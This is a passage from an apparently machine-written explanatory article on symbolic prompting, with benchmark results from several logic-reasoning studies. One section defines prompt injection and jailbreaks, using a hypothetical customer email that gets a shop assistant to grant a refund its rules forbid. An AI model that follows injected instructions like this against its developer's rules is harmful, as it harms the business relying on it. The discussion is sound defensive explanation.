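# Symbolic prompting: writing formal logic into prompts to steer language models, and how well it resists attack

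## What symbolic prompting means

Symbolic prompting means putting formal notation into a prompt, the text that people give to a large language model. The model is a program that continues this text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Most prompts consist of ordinary sentences, but in a symbolic prompt, formal notation (logical rules, set symbols, pseudo-code, a structured data schema) expresses part of the task, the reasoning or the rules. Some people write such prompts to get more accurate reasoning out of a model. Others want to state exactly what the model may and may not do. This second use also concerns security, because developers give models rules about money, private data and dangerous requests, and other people try to get around those rules.

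The term "symbolic prompting" has no settled meaning. *Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for prompts that make a model write its intermediate steps as program code instead of sentences. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025), a study in semiotics, the theory of signs, uses it much more broadly. It counts almost all communication in natural language as symbolic, including a prompt that opens with "Act as a senior software developer". Because that definition covers nearly every prompt, a useful one has to require formal notation.

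### Three uses of symbols in a prompt

Even with that requirement, three different practices go by the name.

A model can reason in symbols. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), which compares formal languages for intermediate reasoning, gives an example in which a model is told that each cat is a carnivore and that Fae is a cat. The model writes out both statements, then concludes that Fae is a carnivore. In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025) add light symbolic notation to such steps. Their prompt contains a few worked examples in the notation, and the model follows the pattern in its own answer without using an outside program.

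Symbols can also be the instructions. van Gassen (2026), in *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages*, replaces sentences with lines such as `∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird) ⇒ select`, which means "select the items that are mammals and are not birds". The argument for this is that a prompt works more like a specification than a message, and prose makes a poor specification because words like "only" and "except" act as logical operators, but their scope is often unclear when a prompt combines several constraints. Van Gassen doesn't explain the symbols to the model, assuming that it already learned them from mathematical and programming text. Other systems do explain their symbols first, which makes it hard to tell whether the symbols or the explanation caused the model's behavior.

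Finally, symbols can form a structured record of state that the model consults and updates during a conversation. A shop's assistant might keep labelled fields such as order number, days since purchase and promises already made. *Fuzzy, Symbolic, and Contextual* (Figueiredo, 2025) uses the term "symbolic prompting" for a tutoring system that keeps such a record about each learner.

In all of these methods, the model does the reasoning. Another design has the model translate a problem into formal statements and then passes them to a solver, a conventional program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. Cheng's *Empowering LLMs with Symbolic Representation and Reasoning* summarizes earlier combinations of language models and symbolic methods as translation followed by symbolic reasoning. A method that includes translation is still symbolic prompting as long as the model also does the reasoning,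 but when a solver does it, the prompt has only produced the solver's input.

The literature often groups both designs together. Of the 14 papers that Sullivan and Elsayed (2024) reviewed in *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?*, eight used a reasoning module outside the model, five relied on elaborate prompting and one on further training alone. They also found no consistent definition of "reasoning" across the papers. A high score for a system with an outside module does not show how much of the reasoning the language model did. Sullivan and Elsayed raise this doubt about one system that plays text-based games.

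### Some basic logic

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Fae is a cat". A predicate, such as Cat(x), describes a property of an unspecified thing x. It is neither true nor false until x is replaced with something specific, as in Cat(Fae), which is a proposition. Four symbols combine propositions and predicates into larger statements.

| Notation | Read as | True when |
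|---|---|---|
| P ∧ Q | P and Q | both P and Q are true |
| ¬P | not P | P is false |
| P → Q (also written ⇒) | if P, then Q | in every case except P true and Q false |
| ∀x P(x) | for all x, P(x) | P is true of everything under discussion |

"Each cat is a carnivore" becomes ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)). A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, which surprises most newcomers. A rabbit is not a cat, so the conditional is true of the rabbit whatever it eats.

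A Horn rule has the form "if P and Q, then R", with any number of conditions, one conclusion and no negation. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) used rules of this shape, with some extensions, to turn a large part of the Act into something a computer could apply. They suggested that an airline could do the same with its ticket refund rules.

Rules in this restricted form can be applied with a very simple procedure called forward chaining. The program starts with the known facts, finds every rule whose conditions are all among them, and adds each rule's conclusion to the facts. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. Given Cat(Fae) and the rule about cats, the first pass adds Carnivore(Fae) and the second adds nothing, so the procedure stops. For rules this simple, the order in which the program applies them does not affect the final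 set of facts.

### One refund rule, written four ways

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service assistant this rule:

> Refund an order if it was bought within 30 days and is unopened, unless it was on clearance.

Formalisation means translating ordinary language into formal logic or code. As a logical formula, the rule becomes:

```
∀x ((Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ ¬Clearance(x)) → Refund(x))
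```

In pseudo-code, which is informal program text for human readers, it looks like this:

```
for each order x:
    if within_30_days(x) and unopened(x) and not clearance(x):
        refund(x)
```

The formula is not yet a Horn rule, because one of its conditions contains "not". The usual remedy is to replace the negation with a positive predicate, here FullPrice(x):

```
Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x)
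```

Sergot and colleagues made the same kind of substitution in the statute, replacing "not born in the U.K." with "born outside the U.K.". For the shop's orders, the substitution is safe only if every order is either full-price or clearance and none is both. A shop that accepts discount codes would have to decide which category those orders belong in.

Suppose two orders are each ten days old and unopened, but order A was full-price and order B was on clearance. The starting facts are Within30Days(A), Unopened(A), FullPrice(A), Within30Days(B), Unopened(B) and Clearance(B). The first pass of forward chaining adds Refund(A), and the second adds nothing. Refund(B) is never added because FullPrice(B) is not among the facts.

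The prose leaves open whether the shop should refund order B. It could mean that this rule doesn't grant clearance refunds, though another rule still could, or that the shop forbids them. The difference matters if the shop adds a rule for defective goods, Faulty(x) → Refund(x), and order B turns out to be broken. The customer would then get a refund under the first reading but not under the second.

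Taken literally, the formula does not forbid anything. Order B does not meet the "if" condition, so the conditional is true whether or not the shop refunds it. An author who wants to ban refunds on clearance items has to state the ban explicitly, for instance as ∀x (Clearance(x) → ¬Refund(x)). That statement is not a Horn rule, because its conclusion is negative. Combined with the rule for faulty goods, it also produces a contradiction, since order B must be both refunded and not refunded.

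In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, the logician Robert Kowalski works through the same difficulty in the nationality statute, where one clause bars a minister from taking away a person's citizenship unless a further condition holds. He treats the clause as a constraint on the whole body of rules and enforces it by adding a condition to every rule that could yield the barred conclusion. For the shop, the rule for faulty goods would become Faulty(x) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x). Adding a condition to this one rule is enough to withhold a refund under it, but banning the refund requires a condition in every rule that could grant one.

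Many logic programs blur the distinction by adopting the closed world assumption, under which anything not known is false. Such a program reports Refund(B) as false because it cannot derive it. Kowalski objects that this turns "if" into "only if" whether or not the author intended it. The assumption can also make two rules that look equivalent give different results when facts are missing. Suppose order C is recent and unopened but has no recorded price. A program using the ¬Clearance version pays the refund because nothing shows that C was on clearance, while one using the FullPrice version does not because nothing shows that C was full-price.

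This problem arises in practice. The nationality statute presumes that an abandoned newborn is a citizen unless someone shows otherwise, but Sergot and colleagues found that one natural encoding denied citizenship to exactly those infants whose parents were unknown. They consider exposing such ambiguities a benefit of formalisation, with or without a computer. They found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, and the intended reading was usually easy to identify. The notation made the choice impossible to overlook, but a person still had to make it.

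### What a model does with a formula

Sergot and colleagues ran their rules in Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter works out what follows from a set of rules. When someone pastes the refund formula into a prompt, nothing executes it. The model receives the text as tokens, which are short pieces of text like a word, part of a word or a symbol. It estimates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. It processes the sign ∧ in the same way as the word "and".

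Given the formula and the details of order B, a capable model will very probably write that no refund is due, and may even write out a correct derivation. But unlike forward chaining, the model's process doesn't have to test each condition, and other text in the prompt can change the prediction. Van Gassen claims only that common symbols have stable associations because training text uses them consistently, and does not assume that models reason formally. Some assistants can send pseudo-code to a separate interpreter and read back the result, in which case the interpreter, not the model, executes the rule.

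A solver's designers decide in advance whether a missing fact counts as false. A bare formula in a prompt doesn't specify this, so the model's answer about order C depends on which convention its training made more likely.

### Terms for attacks

A rule like the shop's would normally sit in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that these instructions may carry more trust than other input. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads and meant to redirect the model from its assigned task. It exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one sequence. NIST calls the attack direct when the user supplies the text, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or other outside source. A customer's email that got the assistant to refund order B against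 the shop's rule would be a prompt injection.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce something its safety training should make it refuse whatever its task, such as instructions for causing serious harm. An injection is meant to interfere with the task a developer has set, so the action it causes can be harmless in other circumstances, such as approving a refund. The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker can use an injection to deliver a jailbreak.

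Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker's data ran as a command. Developers can prevent it with queries that keep data and commands separate. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Logical notation does not add this distinction, but it could still make a rule harder to override by making it clearer or more salient. Whether it does can only be determined by experiment.

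Such experiments usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's aim, as scored by a stated judge. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15 per cent. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model, and the choice affects the rate. A judge that counts every failure to refuse will report a higher rate than one that counts only answers that would really help the attacker. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the judges and the attacks match.

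### Four views and three disputes

Researchers and engineers hold four views on what symbols are good for, and a person can hold more than one. The first, represented by Nguyen and colleagues, is that symbols help a model reason step by step. The second is that a solver should do the logic and the model should only translate. The third, reflected in Van Gassen's work, is that instructions themselves should be written in symbols to make them brief and precise. The fourth is that safety rules belong outside the prompt. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do. In the shop, payment software could look up the price record itself and block the refund.

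These views conflict on three questions. The first is whether a distracting or false statement in the prompt spoils a formal derivation as easily as an informal one. The second is whether a rule written in logic is harder for an attacker to override than the same rule in prose. The third is whether models refuse harmful requests written in symbols as reliably as those written in ordinary sentences.

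## The view that symbols help a model reason step by step

The case for having a language model reason in symbols is that it can decide once what each sentence means and then work on the symbols, much as a student does by turning a word problem into equations. After the model has written "unless it was on clearance" as ¬Clearance(x), it doesn't have to interpret "unless" again at later steps. Short formal steps are also easier to check than paragraphs, because a person or a program can compare each one with the steps before it. If every step has the same form, with facts and a rule on one side and a new fact on the other, a few worked examples can show the model how to continue.

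In *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in which the model translates a problem into logic and then reasons with both the formulas and the original text. They illustrate the mistake they want to prevent with a question about a golf tournament. The leaderboard has one six-way tie, and one of the tied players is from Belgium. The question is whether Descampe, a Belgian player on the leaderboard, is in the tie. A model reasoning in sentences concluded that she was. In logic, the premise about the tie becomes ∃x (Tie(x) ∧ From(x, Belgium)), where ∃x means "there is at least one x". This formula doesn't name anyone. When the model worked from it, it looked for Tie(Descampe), didn't find it, and correctly answered that it was uncertain whether Descampe was in the tie.

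Most experiments on such methods use the same few sets of test problems. ProofWriter and ProntoQA consist of artificial facts and rules, and their hardest questions need five steps of deduction. The problems in FOLIO, written by experts, read more like ordinary text and touch on real-world facts. In LogicalDeduction, the model works out the order of several objects from a list of clues. AR-LSAT contains analytical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

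### Code as a plan for the model

In 2023, Hu and colleagues tested code prompting on GPT-3.5. The model first wrote a short Python program for the problem, and then either the model worked through the program itself or an interpreter ran it. Code prompting is now mainly of historical interest, but these experiments are still useful because they separate the benefit of writing a formal plan from the benefit of having a machine run it.

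One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. With four words, the model was right 71.0 per cent of the time using ordinary chain of thought and 97.2 per cent when it followed its own code. With 12 words, it was right 2.8 per cent of the time using ordinary chain of thought and 75.6 per cent when it followed its own code, compared with 99.8 per cent when an interpreter ran the code. So on the long lists, writing the program accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, and reliable execution for the rest.

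Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the steps. In ordinary chain of thought, the model found each last letter and then joined them all at once, a step that gets harder as the list grows. The program used a loop that added one letter at a time, so each step stayed the same size. The code also removed ambiguity from the question and gave the model a template to follow.

The advantage was narrower than those figures suggest, because the ordinary prompts contained no worked examples. On a second task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. With eight worked examples, ordinary chain of thought scored at least 99 per cent, while the model following its own code never exceeded 88.8 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, code scored slightly below ordinary chain of thought even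 with an interpreter (78.9 against 81.6 per cent). Code helped most when the task repeated one mechanical operation many times.

### Translating the whole problem into logic

Symbolic Chain-of-Thought applies the same idea to deduction. A single language model translates the premises and the question into formulas, plans how to get from the premises to an answer, carries out the plan using rules of inference, and then checks both the translation and the deduction. The original wording stays in the prompt beside the formulas, so the model can recover information lost in translation. *Logic-LM* (2023) instead uses a solver for the deduction.

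Using the method instead of ordinary chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68.1 to 82.5 per cent on ProofWriter, from 70.6 to 83.3 on FOLIO, from 75.3 to 93.0 on LogicalDeduction and from 35.1 to 43.9 on AR-LSAT. On ProntoQA, ordinary chain of thought already scored 98.8, which left little room for improvement. The advantage on ProofWriter grew with the number of deduction steps, from 13.7 per cent on the shallowest problems to 22.3 per cent on the deepest. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained eight to ten points on ProntoQA and ProofWriter but only half a point on FOLIO.

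It is less clear how much of this came from the symbols. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the average loss of accuracy over the five datasets. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points without the final check, and by another 10.4 points when they also removed the planning and solving stages. This left GPT-4 with the formulas but no structured reasoning, and it averaged 67.1 per cent, slightly below the 69.6 per cent for ordinary chain of thought on the same datasets. The formulas alone were therefore not enough to produce the gain. However, the study did not test a version that plans, solves and checks entirely in prose, so some of the gain could come from the extra planning and checking, which would probably help in any notation.

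The final check also has a weakness, because the model that made the error is the one looking for it. A model will also keep going after a badly formed formula, where a solver would stop. Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, and on AR-LSAT their method ran to completion on every problem, while Logic-LM's rate of successful execution was 67.4 points lower. But keeping going also means losing the solver's error message, which would at least have revealed that the translation was bad.

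### Adding derived rules to the prompt

A translation can also leave things out. *Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which people who read books gain knowledge, people who gain knowledge become smarter, and Harry has read *Walden*. An earlier solver-based system omitted the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, so its solver could not conclude that Harry had become smarter.

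Their method adds to the original text without changing it. The model picks out the conditional sentences, replaces their parts with letters, and writes each sentence as a formula. An ordinary Python program then derives further formulas using three laws. Double negation turns "not not P" into P. Contraposition turns "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P". Transitivity joins two conditionals when the conclusion of one is the condition of the other. Finally, the model translates the derived formulas back into sentences and adds them to the prompt. In Harry's case, the added sentence is that a person who reads a book becomes smarter. This is the most literal way to put logic into a prompt, although the model that answers the question receives only prose.

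The shop's refund policy shows how much depends on the extraction step. Suppose the shop also refunds faulty goods, and the model reads "unless it was on clearance" as a ban on clearance refunds. Let F mean that an order is faulty, C that it was on clearance, and R that it gets a refund.

```
Extracted:        F → R      faulty orders get a refund
                  C → ¬R     clearance orders do not
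Contraposition:   R → ¬C
Transitivity:     F → ¬C
Added to prompt:  "If an order is faulty, it was not on clearance."
```

The program applied both laws correctly, but the added sentence is false because order B was on clearance and turned out to be broken. The procedure does not report this contradiction between the two rules, which was noted earlier. If the model had read the clause as a limit on this one rule, the extracted formula would have included the condition ¬C, and the false sentence would not have followed.

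A capable model may notice that such a sentence is absurd. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model repaired a faulty formula while turning it back into prose. However, GPT-3.5 made extraction errors in 40 per cent of the 135 FOLIO problems it worked on.

More surprisingly, their breakdown of those 135 problems shows that faulty logic helped at least as much as correct logic. In the 81 problems where the extraction was correct, adding the sentences fixed 11 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. In the 54 where it was faulty, the additions fixed 14 and spoiled 9. Liu and colleagues also tried skipping the Python program and adding only the extracted conditionals in plain words. On RuleTaker, another set of artificial rules, GPT-3.5 scored 51.9 per cent without the method, 59.4 with it and 59.1 without the derivation step. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from repeating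 the important conditionals, and hardly any from deriving new ones. On FOLIO, however, dropping contraposition lowered the score from 76.0 to 72.2 per cent, which is some evidence that derivation helps.

The method raised accuracy in 35 of 40 comparisons across two models and five datasets, lowered it in three, and left it unchanged in two. The gains were largest where the model was doing the least reasoning without it. When answering directly, GPT-3.5 improved by about seven points on FOLIO and almost ten on ReClor, a set of admission-test questions. When GPT-4 was already using chain of thought, its accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.7 points. One of the main reported gains, 4.35 points on ReClor, amounts to two questions, because the test used only 46.

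### One pass with a running list of facts

Both of these methods need several calls to a model. The Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought of Nguyen and colleagues needs only one. A program numbers the sentences of the problem so that the model can refer to them, and the worked examples show a fixed way of writing each step. For the earlier example about Fae the cat, a simplified answer would look like this:

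```
Rule1: Each cat is a carnivore.
KB = {Fae is a cat}
=> F(KB(Fae is a cat), Rule1) => Fae is a carnivore
KB = {Fae is a cat, Fae is a carnivore}
=> Validate(Question, KB(Fae is a carnivore)) = True
```

KB stands for "knowledge base", the list of everything established so far. The steps imitate forward chaining, but no program defines the function F, so the model writes what F ought to return. The rules stay in ordinary English, which avoids most of the translation problem.

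Nguyen and colleagues compared the method with ordinary chain of thought on three open models and GPT-4. Each cell gives the accuracy with ordinary chain of thought, then with the symbolic version.

| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 68.7 | 74.0 → 89.0 | 58.0 → 59.3 | 56.9 → 55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 → 78.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 77.3 | 66.7 → 65.7 |
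| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 → 77.0 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 81.7 → 86.3 | 74.0 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 → 77.1 | 91.0 → 100.0 | 73.3 → 86.3 | 67.7 → 74.5 |

The improvement on ProofWriter is large. With Qwen3 8B, it came mainly from questions whose right answer was "uncertain". When reasoning in prose, the model had often marked these true or false, the same kind of error as in the Descampe example. Part of the gap reflects a weak baseline, though, because Qwen3 8B scored slightly lower with ordinary chain of thought than the 60.0 per cent it scored when it answered immediately.

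On FOLIO, the three open models scored lower with symbols, and Qwen3 14B lost almost nine points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to outside knowledge. In a question about the tennis player Novak Djokovic, the model reasoning in prose used the fact that Djokovic is a famous athlete, which was not in the premises. The symbolic version used only the premises and missed the expected answer. If this explanation is right, the lower score partly reflects desirable behavior, since a shop would want its assistant to apply the written policy rather than its general impression of how refunds work. But the explanation rests on individual cases. Nguyen and colleagues did not count how often outside knowledge decided the answer, and GPT-4 improved on FOLIO with symbols, although its ordinary chain-of-thought figures come from another research group's experiments.

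A model may imitate the examples in a symbolic prompt without understanding their logic. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced text and altered logical concepts in the prompts for two reasoning datasets. They concluded that models do not truly understand logical rules and that examples in the prompt merely make a right answer more likely. Defenders of symbolic prompting can accept much of this, because they only need the model to produce correct steps reliably. But the finding means that a line in the right format may still be an invalid inference, because the model learned the format and the logic from the same few examples.

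### Translating only the clear parts

If translation causes many of the errors, one remedy is to translate less. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) begins by estimating how often full translation fails. GPT-4 translated five datasets into logic, solvers worked out the answers, and the researchers took a right answer as a sign of a good translation. By this measure, GPT-4 succeeded on 96.0 per cent of LogicalDeduction and 90.5 per cent of ProntoQA, but only 73.8 per cent of FOLIO and 43.0 per cent of AR-LSAT, where the wording is more varied and much of the logic is implicit.

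Hypothesis-driven Backward Logical Reasoning (HBLR) uses two filters to decide which sentences to put into logic. First, fixed rules select sentences whose structure suits logic, such as those with "if", "and" or "or". The model then translates these, compares each formula with its sentence, and restores the original sentence if the match is at all doubtful. In one example, a remark about the weather forecast stays in English, while a sentence saying that the speaker takes an umbrella whenever rain is possible and they have to go out becomes a formula. On average, about 16 per cent of the text remained in English, rising to 37 per cent on AR-LSAT.

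The model then reasons backwards. To find out whether order A gets a refund, it would start from Refund(A), look for a rule with that conclusion, and check whether the rule's conditions hold. This avoids deriving irrelevant facts. The model stops when the premises support or contradict the hypothesis, or when it reaches a step limit, in which case the answer is "unknown".

Li and colleagues tested the method on several models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers.

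| Dataset | GPT-4: ordinary | GPT-4: Symbolic CoT | GPT-4: HBLR | R1: ordinary | R1: Symbolic CoT | R1: HBLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 93.0 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 37.2 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 70.9 | 86.5 |

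"Ordinary" here means ordinary chain of thought, and "Symbolic CoT" is the method of Xu and colleagues. HBLR scored highest on every dataset with both models. When Li and colleagues compared versions of their own method, selective translation beat translating everything by 4.7 points on average and beat translating nothing by 7.2 points. The version that translated nothing still reasoned backwards, but from plain English, so this study isolates the effect of the notation, which the earlier studies did not. Replacing the backward search with forward reasoning lowered the score by 5.7 points, so the order of reasoning mattered about as much as the symbols.

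### Shorthand that models devise themselves

In all of these methods, people chose the notation. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, let models design their own, mainly to save tokens. A model sees a few dozen solved problems and invents a compact notation, with a list of symbols, a simple grammar and rules for use. Other runs of the model test hundreds of these notations on new problems. The system keeps those that give correct answers in few tokens, and the model then revises and recombines them over several generations. For each new question, the model reads short descriptions of the remaining notations and chooses one, or combines several if the question looks hard.

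The results below are for Qwen3 32B and a small model trained on R1's output. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of tokens the model generated per problem. MMLU-Pro tests professional knowledge, GPQA tests expert-level science, and MATH-500 and AIME test competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B: ordinary | Qwen3 32B: shorthand | R1-derived 8B: ordinary | R1-derived 8B: shorthand |
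|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 67.5 / 405 | 68.1 / 118 | 71.1 / 1,789 | 70.3 / 356 |
| GPQA | 54.2 / 983 | 54.0 / 209 | 73.2 / 5,380 | 73.1 / 1,326 |
| GSM8K | 91.3 / 216 | 91.6 / 91 | 92.2 / 433 | 92.4 / 198 |
| MATH-500 | 89.3 / 845 | 89.4 / 206 | 91.2 / 3,544 | 88.1 / 1,753 |
| AIME | 46.8 / 4,572 | 45.2 / 2,038 | 86.2 / 8,190 | 82.5 / 2,979 |

On most of these benchmarks, the models kept their accuracy while writing a fifth to a half as much text. The exceptions were in hard mathematics, where the reasoning model lost three to four points. These counts exclude the input, where describing a notation takes 500 to 2,000 tokens. On an easy question, that can exceed the saving unless the system stores the description and reuses it. Developing the notations also took several days on eight graphics cards.

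Shorthand can also improve accuracy. When Pei and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B three rounds with its notations, it scored 49.2 per cent on GPQA using 565 tokens, compared with 43.8 per cent using 973 tokens for ordinary chain of thought.

This success weakens one of the original arguments for symbols, because a notation that a model evolved for brevity may be hard for a person to read. Pei and colleagues list this as the main risk of their method and suggest that a smaller model could write a readable explanation afterwards. That explanation would be a separate text, so an auditor would still need a way to check that it matches the reasoning.

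### Models already trained to reason

The main objection to this approach is that current models no longer need it. Chain-of-thought prompts became popular when models tended to answer immediately. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, and a prescribed notation may interfere with that reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) makes this argument for mathematics problems, suggesting that imposing a style and format may hold back a model that can already produce a coherent solution.

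The DeepSeek-R1 results support the objection in the case of full translation. Averaged over the five datasets, Symbolic Chain-of-Thought beat ordinary chain of thought by about eight points with GPT-4 (77.0 against 69.1 per cent). With R1 the two were about level (88.2 against 88.4 per cent), and ordinary chain of thought scored higher on three of the five datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that as models reason better, the noise from full translation cancels out its benefits.

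Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, tested this more directly by prompting models to write their reasoning purely in formal logic and comparing the results with ordinary chain of thought on four datasets. GPT-4o scored 5.8 to 12.8 points lower with formal logic on all four. R1 scored lower on three, dropping almost 12 points on FOLIO, but gained one point on ProofWriter. The small Qwen2.5 7B also scored lower on all four, so the drop was not limited to strong models.

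That experiment gives formal reasoning a harder test than most of the methods above do, since they keep some English alongside the symbols. It also limited each answer to 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a model like R1. Under this limit, R1 with ordinary chain of thought scored 68.0 per cent on FOLIO, compared with 93.0 per cent in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The two groups used different samples, but a gap that wide suggests the limit cut some reasoning short. The limit might have reduced accuracy more or less for formal logic than for prose.

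Training also seems to give models some of the rigour that symbolic prompts were supposed to supply. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) examines whether models follow modern logic, in which "all unicorns are white" does not imply that any unicorns exist. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt moved models only part of the way towards this standard. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning came much closer. Small models that had learned from R1's output did not reach the same level, so the effect depends on how developers train a model and not only on whether it writes long answers.

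HBLR is the best evidence against the objection. With R1, it beat ordinary chain of thought on all five datasets, by 13 points on LogicalDeduction and almost 10 on AR-LSAT. But HBLR also adds rounds of checking and revision, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much each part contributed with R1. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. On the evidence so far, a developer using a reasoning model has little reason to make it translate everything into logic, but some reason to try partial translation on problems with many interacting constraints.

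Symbols could still be useful for making steps checkable, even if they no longer improve the reasoning. In Usmanova, Gao and colleagues' *SymStep* (2026), the model solves logic puzzles by making one small claim at a time, in a format such as `DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat`. A conventional program compares each claim with those it has already accepted, rejects contradictions and fills in whatever follows. In an extended version, the program also points the model to the open question with the fewest possible answers left. On 14 puzzles, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku solved none with ordinary chain of thought, 12 with checking, and all 14 with checking and hints.

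Ordinary chain of thought's score of zero should be treated with some caution. Haiku solved two of the same puzzles by answering immediately, and in one case that Usmanova and colleagues print, it reasoned correctly and then contradicted itself in the final summary. Ordinary chain of thought was also right on all eight arithmetic problems. Unexpectedly, hints alone were enough to solve every puzzle, while checking alone reached 72 per cent, so the model's main difficulty was knowing what to work on next. The program tests only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones, so it accepts an invented fact that contradicts none of them.

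## The view that a solver should do the logic

The program that Usmanova and colleagues used only checks claims, and the model still has to produce them. In a more radical design, the model only translates the problem for a solver, which does all the deduction.

The case for this design is that a solver's rules of inference lead from true statements only to other true statements. If the formal statements match the problem, whatever the solver proves is correct, however long the derivation. A language model has no such guarantee, because it predicts each step and can get any of them wrong. If a model got each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a five-step derivation would be free of errors 86 per cent of the time, but a 16-step derivation only 61 per cent.

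A model can also add unstated assumptions. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) describes a ProofWriter problem in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether Bob was white. The model correctly derived that Bob was green, then concluded that he was not white because people in such puzzles usually have one colour. The puzzle contained no such rule, and the right answer was "unknown". A solver would make this mistake only if its input included the assumption.

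### How Logic-LM works

*Logic-LM* established the usual form of this design in 2023. The prompt describes the grammar of a formal language and gives a few sample translations. The model then writes the facts, rules and question of a new problem in that language. For order A in the shop, the result might look like this:

```
Facts:  Within30Days(A)   Unopened(A)   FullPrice(A)
Rule:   Within30Days(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ FullPrice(x) → Refund(x)
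Query:  Refund(A)
```

The system passes this text to one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem. Pyke chains if-then rules together. Prover9 proves theorems in first-order logic, which is the logic used so far, with predicates, ∀ and ∃. A Python package handles ordering puzzles, and Z3, a solver from Microsoft, looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints. If the solver cannot read its input, it returns an error message. The model gets the faulty text, the message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections, and tries again until the error is gone or it runs out of attempts. Finally, fixed rules or a language model turn the solver's output into an answer in words.

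The table shows GPT-4's results, in per cent, before any repairs. When a translation did not run, the system used ordinary chain of thought instead.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
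| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

The solver helped on four of the five datasets, and on ProofWriter its advantage was largest on the problems that needed the most steps. But the last two columns show two weaknesses. On AR-LSAT, two thirds of the translations did not run, so most of the answers counted as Logic-LM's came from chain of thought. On ProntoQA, every translation ran, but one answer in six was wrong. The solver's deductions are reliable, so those errors almost certainly came from the translation.

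Repair helped with the first weakness but not the second. On FOLIO it raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy among them fell from 80.4 to 79.9 per cent. The error messages concern grammar, so they help a model write a well-formed formula but not necessarily the right one. In one problem GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and put two people in the wrong order, but the constraint was well formed, so there was no error message.

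### Constraints instead of a procedure

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into parsing the text, planning a solution and carrying it out. In ordinary chain of thought, the model does all three. When the model writes a program, as in the code-prompting experiments of Hu and colleagues, it still plans the solution, but an interpreter carries it out. In SatLM, the model only parses the text into a list of what must be true, and the solver Z3 plans and carries out the solution.

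One of their examples is a word problem about three people who have caught 339 Pokémon in total. Alex caught five more than Stan, and Stan caught 13 fewer than four times Adelwolfe's number. To write a program that computes Stan's number, the model first has to rearrange the equations. It did this wrongly, and the program returned −94. Chain of thought gave 66. For SatLM, the model only had to write down the equations, which look like this in simplified form:

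```
alex = stan + 5
stan = 4 × adelwolfe − 13
alex + stan + adelwolfe = 339
```

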